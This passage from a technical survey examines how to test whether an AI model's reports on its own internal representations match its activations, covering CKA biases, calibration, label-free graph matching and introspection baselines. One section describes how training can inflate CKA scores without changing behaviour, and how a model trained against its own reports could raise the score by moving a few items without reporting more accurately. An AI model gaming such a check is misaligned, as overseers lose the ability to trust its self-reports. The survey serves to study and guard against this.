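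They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at pictures of objects. The brain scans covered one picture from each of 720 categories. When the researchers shuffled the recordings so that each picture's network activations were paired with the brain's response to a different picture, ordinary CKA dropped only slightly for the brain scans and not at all for recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled recordings and positive but small for correctly paired brain scans. Only the debiased scores reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas match early layers of a network and later areas match later ones.

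Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA detects a general structure typical of brain recordings, which survives shuffling. The participation ratio offers a simpler explanation, since the average shuffled score depends only on the two ratios and the number of items. It also explains why, in their tests, random numbers with the same average and spread as each brain measurement scored only as high as other random numbers. Generating numbers this way makes the measurements independent of each other, which raises the participation ratio.

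Debiasing removes the average inflation but not the variation around it, so a small sample can still produce a high score by chance. With four items, the correction also discards most of the information. The debiased score of the original ratings is 0.966, but swapping C and D gives exactly the same value, as do six other relabellings. Under ordinary CKA, the report's own labelling scores highest of the 24 possible ones, but by less than 0.01.

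### One item can decide the score

Because CKA uses the sizes of inner products, an item far from the rest can outweigh all the others. Davari and colleagues calculated what happens when a researcher copies a set of activations and moves some of the copies further and further in one direction. For a single moved item, the CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

(1/(n − 1)) × (squared length of the item ÷ average squared length) × √PR,

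where the lengths and the participation ratio are those of the original activations. If 1,000 activations have a participation ratio of 25 and the moved item has average length, the limit is 0.005. The other 999 activations remain exactly where they were. The limit isn't exactly zero, and in an experiment with 10,000 images the researchers had to move the item a long way to get a low score.

Moving a whole group of points lowers CKA over a shorter distance than moving a single point. Davari and colleagues placed 10,000 random points in each of two separate cubes and moved the second cube away from the first. CKA soon fell below 0.2, even though the distances within each cube had not changed and the two groups were still separate. They also moved one class of images in a trained network's last hidden layer, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly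 zero, while the same linear classifier identified more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move.

A far-off item can also raise the score of a poor report. Suppose we add a fifth item at (100, 0) to the original four. A report that only separates this item from the others scores 0.998, although it contains nothing about how A, B, C and D relate to one another. Davari and colleagues cite a real case in which a few dominant images caused the high CKA that researchers had observed among the later layers of large networks. An evaluator can check for this by removing each item in turn and recomputing the score.

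### Changing the score without changing behaviour

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce particular CKA scores. They started with a network that classified 85.9% of test images correctly and had a characteristic pattern of similarities between its layers. They then trained it further to keep its original outputs and match a chosen table of CKA scores.

| Target | Accuracy afterwards |
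|---|---|
| High CKA between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High CKA between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4% |

They could even make the table of scores look like a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword, with the networks' accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network trained for high CKA between all layers, training had moved some images of a single class away from the rest, much as in the calculation for moved items, although no one had specified this method.

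Two other experiments support this result. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), researchers inserted a linear layer into a trained network and trained it to lower the CKA between the activations on either side. The score fell below 0.7 with essentially no change in accuracy, whereas aligned layers of separately trained networks averaged around 0.9. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports training language models for low CKA to try to make them differ from one another. Their activations had low scores, but their training signals for next-word prediction and their outputs remained highly similar.

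Someone who writes a report about a finished model cannot move its activations, so these methods do not directly help a false report. They matter if developers train a model to score well against its own reports, because the training could raise CKA by moving a few items instead of making the reports more accurate. A low score is also weak evidence that two systems work differently. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) lists insensitivity to what networks do among the main criticisms of measures like CKA. Davari and colleagues advise using several measures together rather than abandoning CKA, and acknowledge that many applications may never encounter the problematic changes.

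### Calibration by permutation

Debiasing corrects one comparison at a time, but researchers often compute many and publish the highest score. Gröger and colleagues describe a width confounder and a depth confounder. Wider models score higher because their activations have more coordinates per item, and deeper models do because they have more layers to search. For example, comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer model produces 768 scores to choose from.

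Their remedy works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. For a single comparison, an evaluator would:

1. Compute the observed score, s.
2. Shuffle which item goes with which in one of the systems, recompute the score, and repeat at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including s, and find the threshold τ that only the top 5% exceed.
4. Report max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)), along with the share of all these scores, counting s itself, that are at least as high as s.

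A calibrated score of 0 means the match is no better than shuffled pairings often achieve, and a perfect match still scores 1. If 50 items give a raw score of 0.98 and the threshold is 0.972, the calibrated score is 0.29.

An evaluator who reports the best score from many layers has to repeat the whole search for each shuffle, applying the same shuffle to all layers and adding the best shuffled score to the list. In simulations with unrelated random data, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest raw CKA was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflated the result, but calibrating the maximum itself removed the inflation.

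They also tested the procedure on unrelated data, varying the width, sample size and type of random noise. It found a match in at most about 5% of these cases, as intended. Its chance of detecting a real match rose quickly as the shared signal grew. Calibrated CKA scores closely agreed with those from the debiased estimator. RSA scores for unrelated data stayed near zero even without calibration.

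To calibrate a score for a prose report, an evaluator would shuffle the descriptions among the items while keeping the text embeddings the same. As with RSA, this does not show whether the descriptions contain much detail. In the four-item example, shuffling only within the groups {A, B} and {C, D} leaves four labellings. The report clearly distinguishes A from B, since its score falls from 0.964 to 0.768 or 0.760 in the two labellings that swap them. Swapping only C and D barely lowers the score, to 0.956. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles for a different reason, because the usual p-values can be wrong if the items come in related groups.

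### What survived of the convergence claim

Gröger and colleagues developed the procedure to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the language model's capability. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so the two confounders could produce the same rise.

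The new study followed the original design. It used 1,024 images with matching texts and extracted activations from every layer of language models from three families and vision models from five, giving 204 pairs of models. For each pair, it recorded the highest similarity between any two layers. It then measured how strongly these scores correlated with the language models' capability, before and after calibration.

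| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappears. They still find increasing agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not about the exact distances between them. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A comparison of video models with language models gave the same pattern.

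The result for overall geometry is less clear-cut than the conclusion suggests, because a correlation of 0.45, though weaker than 0.86, is not negligible. The best evidence that the trend was spurious comes from debiased CKA. Debiasing alone left a correlation of 0.65, and calibration, which also corrects for the search over layers, removed the rest.

After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models still matched better than chance on both overall geometry and nearest neighbours, so the study doesn't show that their geometries are unrelated. Calibration did remove most of the evidence that the overall match improves with capability. Gröger and colleagues present their hypothesis as a refinement of the original one, because two systems with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

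## Can a report be matched when nobody knows which item corresponds to which?

To use RSA or CKA, an evaluator has to know which reported item stands for which activation. Some reports do not include this information, such as a diagram of eight unnamed concepts, or one whose nodes stand for units that nobody has labelled. The evaluator can still search for the correspondence that makes the two structures agree best. But that correspondence always scores at least as high as the true one, so the search can hide a report's errors. It can also find a good match between unrelated structures.

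### Comparing links when the labels are known

When the labels are known, the simplest score is edge overlap, the share of links that two diagrams have in common. In the four-item example, we link two activations if they are less than 3.5 apart, and two reported items if their rating is below 5.5. The internals then form the path A–B–C–D and the report forms the path A–B–D–C. Both contain AB and CD, so two of the three links agree. This is weak evidence of a match, because if we assign the report's labels at random, the two paths share 1.5 links on average, and half of all labellings give at least two shared links.

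A single cutoff can leave an isolated item with no links. Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids this by giving every item the same number of neighbours, k. For each item, we list its k nearest neighbours in each structure, compute the fraction that the two lists share, and average over the items. With k = 1, the report scores a perfect 1, because A and B are each other's nearest neighbours in both structures, and so are C and D. With k = 2, it scores 0.875, because B's two nearest neighbours are A and C in the model but A and D in the report. With n items, a random labelling would average k/(n − 1), which here is 0.33 for k = 1 and 0.67 for k = 2.

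With k = 1, though, a report that only sorts the items into {A, B} and {C, D} would also score 1, since no nearest-neighbour link joins the two groups. A minimum spanning tree has to join them because it connects all n items, using n − 1 links. To build one, we go through the pairs from closest to most distant and link each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. The model's tree and the report's tree share two of their three links, AB and CD, but the report's tree incorrectly joins the two groups with BD instead of BC.

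### Agreeing on relations but not on distances

Neighbour and tree overlap both ignore how long the links are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Gröger and colleagues had found that more capable vision and language models increasingly agree about nearest neighbours but not about overall geometry. The 2026 paper objects that this comparison changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them.

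They separated the two by scoring spanning trees (global) and each item's ten neighbours (local), both with and without requiring distances to agree. Otherwise they followed Gröger and colleagues' design, with 204 pairs of vision and language models and the same score calibration.

To bring in distances, they first put both systems on a common scale and then gave each shared link a weight of

(shorter distance ÷ longer distance)^(1/τ).

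A smaller τ is stricter. If one system's distance is 10% longer than the other's, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01.

| τ | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept | Significant pairs, neighbours | Significant pairs, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 204 | 204 |
| 1 | 86% | 83% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 204 | 204 |
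| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 204 | 174 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 183 | 82 |

A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, so the trend with model size is more informative. When distances did not count, the average correlation between a language model's size and its score, within a family of models, was 0.91 for neighbours and 0.77 for trees. At the strictest setting, these fell to 0.29 and 0.13. For the size of the vision model, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.36 for neighbours and from 0.89 to −0.17 for trees. You and colleagues conclude that larger models agree more about which items are related, both locally and globally, but that the trend weakens once distances have to agree as well. They found the same pattern with cosine similarities and with video.

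The distances roughly agreed, however. At τ = 1 the weight is the ratio of the two distances, so keeping 86% of the score suggests that the distances of shared neighbours typically differed by about 15 to 20%. The strictest settings require agreement to within a small fraction of 1%, which no report with ratings from 0 to 10 could provide.

The tree and the neighbours also overlap more than the labels "global" and "local" suggest. The tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, so more than half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. This may partly explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. You et al. acknowledge that tree links may join nearby items and that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

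The design is useful for reports however one interprets the trend. A sentence such as "this state is closer to the second than to the third" compares distances without giving their values, and an evaluator can score it on that comparison alone.

### Letting the correspondence vary

Suppose now that the labels are missing. We can write a diagram as a table with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Let M be the table for the internals and R the table for the report. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column, and PRPᵀ is the report's table after its items have changed places accordingly. Graph matching looks for the reordering that makes the tables most alike:

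minimum over all P of ‖M − PRPᵀ‖.

With the Frobenius norm, the squared result counts each mismatched pair twice, because both tables are symmetric. Half of it is the graph edit distance. *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein* (Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen, 2026) defines this distance as the smallest number of links one must add or delete to turn one graph into a copy of the other. Broader versions also penalize adding or deleting nodes, which helps when a report leaves an item out.

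If the four-item report keeps its labels, matching it to the internals takes two edits, deleting BD and adding BC. If the labels can be reassigned, swapping C and D turns one path into the other, so the edit distance drops to zero and the report's only error goes undetected.

Gromov–Wasserstein matching does the same with distances instead of links. If D holds the distances between activations and D′ the report's ratings, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, it minimises

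Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

over all items i and j in the model and k and l in the report. The table Γ takes the place of the permutation. Its entry Γ_ik is the share of internal item i that goes to reported item k, so an item can be split among several counterparts. Every item has the same total weight. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance depends only on the worst pair, whereas this sum includes the error for every pair.

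Keeping the distances is not enough to recover the four-item report's labels. Of the 24 possible one-to-one correspondences, the one with the lowest total error swaps C and D.

| Comparison with the internals | Report's own labels | Best labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shared links, out of 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Edit distance | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of squared distance errors over the six pairs | 0.076 | 0.069 |

The sum assumes that the ratings use their scale evenly. If they do not, the evaluator can adjust them first. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), a comparison of people with multimodal language models, gives the two sets of similarities the same distribution before matching. *RankAlign* (2026), a method for matching image categories to their names, keeps only the order of the similarities, so stretching the scale does not affect the result.

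### What the search costs

Four items can be matched one-to-one with four others in 24 ways, ten with ten in 3,628,800 ways, and twenty with twenty in more than 10¹⁸ ways. A known algorithm can check whether two graphs match exactly without trying every correspondence, and it is only somewhat slower than polynomial time. Finding the best imperfect match is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

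Researchers had long said that Gromov–Wasserstein matching is also NP-hard, but Breitung and colleagues found no correct proof in the literature and supplied one in October 2026. A few weeks later, Soh (2026) gave another in *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, showing that a fast way to compute the distance would also give a fast way to decide whether a network contains a closed route that visits every node once. Some special cases can be solved quickly. For example, Breitung and colleagues show how to find the correspondence with the smallest worst-case error when one of the two graphs is a chain.

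In practice, researchers use approximations. A common method for Gromov–Wasserstein matching works as follows:

1. Start with a random table Γ.
2. Work out how much it would cost to pair each internal item with each reported item if the rest of Γ stayed as it is.
3. Solve the easier problem of finding the cheapest pairing at those costs, usually with an added term that rewards spreading items over several counterparts.
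4. Replace Γ with the solution and repeat until it stops changing.

The procedure can stop at a table that no small change improves, even though a very different table would be much better. Researchers therefore run it many times and keep the result with the lowest error.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) show how much this matters in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. They matched ten categories of image to ten category names using only the distances within each set. Ten categories are few enough to check every correspondence, so they knew which was best. For one pair of models, the best correspondence labelled all ten categories correctly. A Gromov–Wasserstein solver of the kind just described got 34% right on average and another popular approximation got 38%, and neither ever found the best correspondence.

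Schnaus and colleagues also built a better solver. It computes a lower bound on the error of any correspondence, so a correspondence that reaches the bound must be optimal. The solver could prove optimality for up to 40 categories, while a commercial program found no solution to larger problems within an hour and a half. But the new solver's running time grows with the fifth power of the number of items, and at 100 items a large gap remained between its best correspondence and the bound.

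### Symmetric structures

Even a perfect search cannot recover labels that the structure does not determine. If the internal path is A–B–C–D and the reported path is A–B–D–C, two correspondences match them perfectly, because a path has the same structure from either end. One pairs internal A, B, C and D with reported A, B, D and C. The other pairs them with reported C, D, B and A, which gets every label wrong.

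Matching is more ambiguous for shapes with more symmetry. If a model arranged the days of the week evenly around a circle, the seven rotations and their mirror images would give fourteen equally good correspondences, only one of which labels all seven days correctly. In a diagram that links each of n items to every other, all n! correspondences are equally good.

Real distances are rarely exactly symmetric, and the six in the four-item example all differ. The search depends on these irregularities, which must be larger than the report's errors. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) makes a similar point about matching two unlabelled sets of vectors. Their averages and covariances cannot determine how to rotate one set onto the other, but finer features of their geometry can.

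### Why unrelated structures match

With free labels, a report that contains no information about the internals can still score well on the four items. Of the 20 ways to draw three links among them, 12 are paths, so a random three-link diagram has a 60% chance of matching the internals perfectly, compared with 5% when the labels are fixed. The other eight diagrams are stars and triangles, which still share two of three links with the internals under the best labelling. The worst possible score with free labels is therefore two of three links, the same as the report's score with its own labels.

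One might hope that larger structures would be harder to match by accident. Ding, Du and Gong (2022), in *A polynomial-time approximation scheme for the maximal overlap*, worked out what happens for two unrelated random graphs with n nodes each, in which any two nodes are linked with probability n^(−α), where α is between ½ and 1. Under the best correspondence, the number of shared links approaches

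n / (2α − 1).

The chance that any one correspondence produces ρn shared links is roughly n^(−ρ(2α−1)n). There are n!, or roughly nⁿ, correspondences to try. Multiplying the two shows that we should expect some correspondence to succeed as long as ρ(2α − 1) is less than 1.

With α = ¾ and 10,000 nodes, each graph has about 50,000 links. Under a correspondence fixed in advance, the two graphs share about 50 links by chance. Under the best correspondence, the formula gives 20,000, although it is exact only in the limit of very large graphs. Ding and colleagues also found a polynomial-time algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to this maximum, so we can't assume that such matches are too hard to find. The problem is much milder for dense graphs. When α is below ½, all correspondences share nearly the same number of links, in relative terms. Diagrams that people can read usually have few links,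 so they are closer to the sparse case, where the problem is worse.

Shuffling the labels and recomputing the score can show what RSA or CKA score to expect by chance. This doesn't work when the method searches over all labellings, because the search undoes the shuffle and returns the same best score. The evaluator instead needs a control built from unrelated structures.

Fishkind, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *The Phantom Alignment Strength Conjecture*, propose such a control. They score a correspondence by its alignment strength,

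1 − (mismatched pairs) ÷ (average number of mismatched pairs over all correspondences),

which is 0 for a typical random labelling and 1 for a perfect match. The four-item report scores 0.33 with its own labels, since two pairs are mismatched and the average is three. In one experiment, they generated pairs of random graphs with 30 nodes, revealed the correct counterparts of 15, and computed the best correspondence for the other 15 exactly. When the true correlation between the graphs was below about 0.44, the search usually returned a wrong correspondence, and its average strength was still about 0.44. They call this phantom alignment strength. With 1,000 nodes and half of all pairs linked, their approximate solver's phantom strength is about 0.12.

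Fishkind and colleagues conjecture that the phantom strength is also the threshold for success. The best correspondence is the correct one if the true correlation is above this threshold, and very different from the correct one otherwise. They therefore advise generating two unrelated random graphs with the same number of nodes and links as the real ones, matching them with the same solver, and counting a real match only if its score clearly exceeds the random graphs' score. Their simulations support the conjecture when every pair of nodes follows the same random rule. It holds less well when nodes come in groups with different densities of links, as words from different categories probably would, although a control of this kind still helped.

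### Matching colours without labels

Label-free matching recovered nearly all of the labels in one study of a language model's reports. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, compared how people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rate the differences between 93 colours. The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. The models rated every pair on the same scale from 0 to 7, given only the six-character codes that represent colours on web pages, and the researchers averaged five ratings per pair.

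The researchers gave the matching procedure the two tables of ratings without the colour names. They ran it 500 times from random starting points and kept the result with the lowest error. They used the colour names only afterwards, counting a colour as matched if its largest share in Γ went to the same colour in the other table. They also tested two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB, in case the models were simply computing distances from the colour codes.

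| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Spearman correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Random guessing would match one colour in 93, or 1.1%. LAB scores slightly below GPT-4 and above GPT-3.5 on RSA, but the matching procedure recovered 85 colours for GPT-4 and only four for LAB. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that a correlation can be high even when individual items do not match.

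The matching rate also has a weakness, because it counts near misses as complete failures. Many of the colours that the procedure mismatched for GPT-3.5 were matched to similar shades. A gap of 0.06 in correlation can therefore become a gap of 87 percentage points in the matching rate if the search finds the right arrangement at the higher correlation but not at the lower one.

The study also compared one set of ratings with another. Kawakita and colleagues could not obtain GPT-4's internal representations of the colours, and they say it remains unclear whether these resemble human ones. Testing GPT-4's ratings as a report on its internals would require matching them to its activations.

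### Later work on internal representations

More recent studies have matched the internals of neural networks to human judgements or to other networks, but not to the same model's reports. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) used the same method on 1,854 everyday objects. For one version of CLIP, a vision model trained on images with captions, it matched 26.2% of the objects to human similarity judgements without labels, compared with 0.05% by guessing. A vision model trained on images alone aligned poorly with the human judgements.

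Studies have matched vision models to language models, but not reliably. They measure error as the share of captions ranked above an image's true caption, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports an average error of 0.154 over 21 pairs of models, compared with 0.0006 for a version of CLIP trained on 400 million matched pairs. The paper describes the result as recovering coarse structure but not the exact correspondence.

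Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, examined how often such searches fail. Their baseline alternates between finding the best one-to-one matching for a given rotation between the two spaces and finding the best rotation for that matching. They ran it five times on each of 21 pairs of models, and it failed in 68 of the 105 runs, where they counted an error above 0.05 as a failure. They warn that the quantity the search maximises can be high even when the matches are wrong, so a researcher without labels might not notice.

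Their solution uses correspondences that are already known. All the vision models had processed the same images, and all the language models had processed the same texts, so Yin and colleagues merged each group into one shared space and matched only the two merged spaces. None of the 105 runs failed, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010. On one hard pair of models, this worked slightly better than giving the baseline search 1,000 correctly matched examples. An error of 0.010 is still far too high to identify single items, since about 400 wrong captions in a collection of 40,000 would rank above the right one.

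An evaluator could use this idea by collecting several reports on the same items, for example with differently worded prompts, and averaging them before the search. This would remove errors specific to one prompt, but not errors that all the reports share.

### When recovered labels are strong evidence

Recovering known labels is much better evidence than a low error, because the search had no access to the labels. A random correspondence gets one label right on average, however many items there are, and the chance of getting dozens right is negligible. So when the labels are known, the evaluator can hide them, run the search, and then compare the result with them.

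One correct label is too low a bar for detailed agreement, though. If a report only sorts the items into groups, and the search matches the groups correctly but has to guess within each one, it will get one label right per group on average. Sorting 93 colours into about ten families of similar shades would yield about ten correct labels, so GPT-3.5's eleven is no better than a rough sorting could produce. Explaining GPT-4's 85 this way would require 85 groups, nearly one per colour. CLIP's 26.2% corresponds to 486 correctly labelled objects and would require groups of fewer than four objects on average.

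With few items, coarse agreement is harder to rule out. Schnaus and colleagues used ten image categories, six of animals and four of vehicles. A matching that separated animals from vehicles and guessed within each group would get at least eight right once in about 785 attempts, and all ten once in 17,280. The best vision models scored 80% on one set of images and 100% on another, but they were selected from dozens.

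Every earlier decision also has to be made without the labels. For their larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used the known labels to pick the categories on which the vision and language models agreed best. This was reasonable for testing whether any large set can be matched, but the high accuracies on those sets don't indicate how accurately an arbitrary set could be matched. Kawakita and colleagues avoided this problem because they used only the error to choose among their 500 runs.

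If no labels exist, the evaluator can check whether independent searches agree. Yin and colleagues compared the matches from one pair of models with those implied by pairs that share neither model, and found that low agreement revealed failed searches. High agreement is less conclusive, because several searches could return the same wrong match if the structure is nearly symmetric.

Failing to recover the labels is weaker evidence against a report than success is in its favour, because the solver may have missed the best correspondence. When the labels are known, the evaluator can check this by computing the error of the true correspondence. If that error is lower than the error of the correspondence the search found, the solver missed a better match. In the four-item example, the true correspondence has the higher error (0.076 against 0.069), so the ratings caused the failure. The search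 pairs A and B correctly but swaps C and D, the two items whose distances from B are in the wrong order in the report.

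## Could a report match the model only because both reflect the same world?

A label-free search matched 85 of 93 colours between GPT-4's ratings and people's, far more than chance would produce, even though GPT-4 had no access to anyone's visual system. GPT-4 learned from what people wrote about the colours they see, and people and GPT-4 both place orange near red because of what those colours are like. A report on a model's internals can match them for the same reason. If a report rates "tiger" and "lion" as similar, and the model's activations for the two words are close together, the report's author may have examined the activations or may just know about animals.

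A report and a model can correlate because the same world influences both, which is a common-cause problem. Shuffling the items does not reveal it, because pairing the description of "tiger" with the activation for "spoon" lowers the score no matter how the author arrived at the description. Suppose the four items A to D are words, and someone who knows the words but has never seen the model gives the same ratings as the report. Those ratings have the same rank correlation with the model, 0.943.

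Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, distinguish a description's accuracy from its grounding, which requires the description to arise from the process it describes. Such a score does not separate the two. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, similarly count a self-report as introspective only if a causal process links the internal state to the report.

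An accurate report without grounding can still be useful to someone who only wants a map of the animal words. Relying on it for things nobody has checked is risky, because general knowledge gives the right answer only where the model is ordinary, and people most need a report where the model is unusual.

### What a model's answers reveal about its own activations

Schiekiera and colleagues measured how much a model's answers match its own activations and how much of that match an outsider could have supplied. They gave eight models two tasks using the same 5,000 nouns. In the forced-choice task, the model picked two related words out of sixteen, over about 12.5 million trials. In the free-association task, the model saw only the cue word and produced five related words. Each model did this 126 times per cue, for a total of about 5 million trials.

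The researchers turned each task's answers into a table of similarities and correlated it with the similarities among the same model's activations, layer by layer. They did the same for three tables that contain nothing from the model under study. These averages cover all models, layers and ways of presenting the words:

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
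| Activations of the other seven models, averaged | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, word vectors learned from patterns of word use | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

A model's forced choices match its activations much better than generic word vectors do. But the activations of seven other models, obtained without querying this one, match its activations even better. Part of this advantage may come from the prompts, since the researchers extracted all the models' activations in the same contexts. The correlation with the other models was about 0.8 when each word appeared in a single fixed prompt and 0.57 when the researchers averaged over fifty natural sentences.

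To test what a model's answers add to predictions from other models, Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression on pairs drawn from 80% of the words and predicted the similarities among the rest. FastText, BERT and the other models together explained 56.9% of the variation on average. Adding forced choices raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free associations raised it by 0.2. The gain from forced choices was sometimes much larger, reaching 15.9 points for gemma-2-9b-it with natural sentences, but it averaged only 0.4 points when the researchers did not centre the activations. The answers therefore contain some information specific to the model, but most of their match with the activations can also be predicted from other models.

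The answers still differ markedly between models. A classifier was given a cue word's similarity to 1,000 other words, based on one model's forced choices. It identified the model 99.96% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. With similarities based on free associations, it was right 58.7% of the time. Small, consistent habits, such as favouring certain words, could be enough to identify a model without revealing how it arranges its activations.

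The poor result for free association doesn't show that models lack access to their internals when they answer freely. Responses could be any word, so two cues often shared few responses, which made their similarity hard to estimate. The study also used only frequent English nouns, which outsiders know a lot about. Its baselines did not include another model's forced choices, which would be the closest equivalent to an outsider filling in the same questionnaire.

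### How different systems come to share a geometry

A common cause can also make two systems look alike when they process their inputs in different ways. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect. They call it a modulation effect when the score for the same two systems depends on which items the researcher chose. One of their simulations produced both effects with a single pixel:

1. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships, and measured how far apart it placed each pair of categories.
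2. They searched for ten positions in the image, one per category, whose distances from one another closely tracked those measurements (a rank correlation above 0.9).
3. They added one pixel to every photograph, at the position for its category, and trained a second network on the altered photographs.
4. They tested both networks with and without the pixel. The second network was almost perfect with it and near chance without it, so it relied on the pixel. The first did equally well either way.
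5. They compared the two networks' dissimilarity tables.

On photographs with the pixel, the RSA score between a network that used the picture's content and one that used the pixel was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was low without the pixel. It was also much lower when the researchers chose pixel positions whose distances did not track the first network's geometry.

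A similar method produced matches with brain recordings. A network trained to rely on a small patch of pixels matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did, provided the distances between patches tracked those in the recordings. In another version, the researchers placed the patches without using brain data. They followed the obvious hierarchy of the categories, with living things near one another and faces closer to other faces than to bodies. This network matched human visual cortex as well as one trained on ordinary images, so common knowledge of the categories was enough to produce the match.

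Dujmović and colleagues added these cues deliberately, so their simulations don't show that similar cues explain published results. A later paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that existing image sets probably contain such cues.

For words, one natural candidate is concreteness, how far a word refers to something we can see or touch. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, had 40 people pick the odd one out in all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 German nouns. The similarities implied by these choices had correlations of 0.14 to 0.53 with those of five language models. Subtracting the estimated effect of concreteness from each model's word vectors lowered the correlations by 20.6% on average. Removing word length, frequency or spelling similarity never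 lowered them by more than 7.6%.

Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions. Their results support a weaker claim, because about four-fifths of the correlation remained after they removed concreteness. They also chose nouns that varied in concreteness and limited the variation in several other properties, which could have produced a modulation effect. Still, the study shows that an outsider could partly match most of the models with very little information, since a table based only on how concrete people find each word correlated at 0.16 to 0.30 with four of the five.

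### When the wording supplies the structure

The shared cause can also be the wording of the questions. *COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) studied software that scores psychiatric questionnaires from recorded interviews. The 275 participants (in samples of 189 and 86) had also answered the 25 questions about depression and trauma themselves. An embedding model compared what each person said in the interview with the wording of each question. Two questions counted as related if the same people tended to score high on both.

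Questions with similar wording get similar scores whatever people say. For instance, both questionnaires ask about sleep in nearly the same words, so any talk about sleep raises the scores on both questions. In the first sample, the relations among the speech-based scores correlated at 0.68 with the similarity of the questions' wording and at only 0.42 with the relations among people's own answers. In the second sample, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.36.

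Lin then assigned each person's questionnaire answers to someone else. The agreement between the two geometries did not change, because a table of relations among questions does not record who gave which answers. Scores for individual people did depend on the pairing. When a scoring model judged whether speech supported or contradicted each question, the depression score correlated at 0.54 with the person's own total, and shuffling the people reduced this to between −0.15 and 0.14. So the interviews carried information about individuals, mostly about their general level of distress, but comparing geometries could not detect it.

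An evaluator of model reports can adapt this test by keeping the items fixed and swapping the models. If a report on one model fits another model's activations equally well, the match is not evidence of access to the first model. Prose reports require a further check, since descriptions of "tiger" and "lion" may have similar text embeddings just because they contain those words. Embedding only the words themselves shows how much of the score comes from the names.

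### An outsider's report as the baseline

The most direct control is to ask someone without access to the model's internals to write a report on the same items, then score it the same way. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison in its definition of introspection. A process counts as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

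Song and colleagues applied this to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model can sometimes seem to know this internal setting, because it can tell from a sentence it has written whether its temperature is high or low. But they found that models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the clues are in the style of the text, where anyone can find them.

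Methods that translate activations into prose face the same challenge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods in which one model is given another's activations and answers questions about them, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the answering model only the original text.

| Method | Correct answers, Llama | Correct answers, Ministral |
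|---|---|---|
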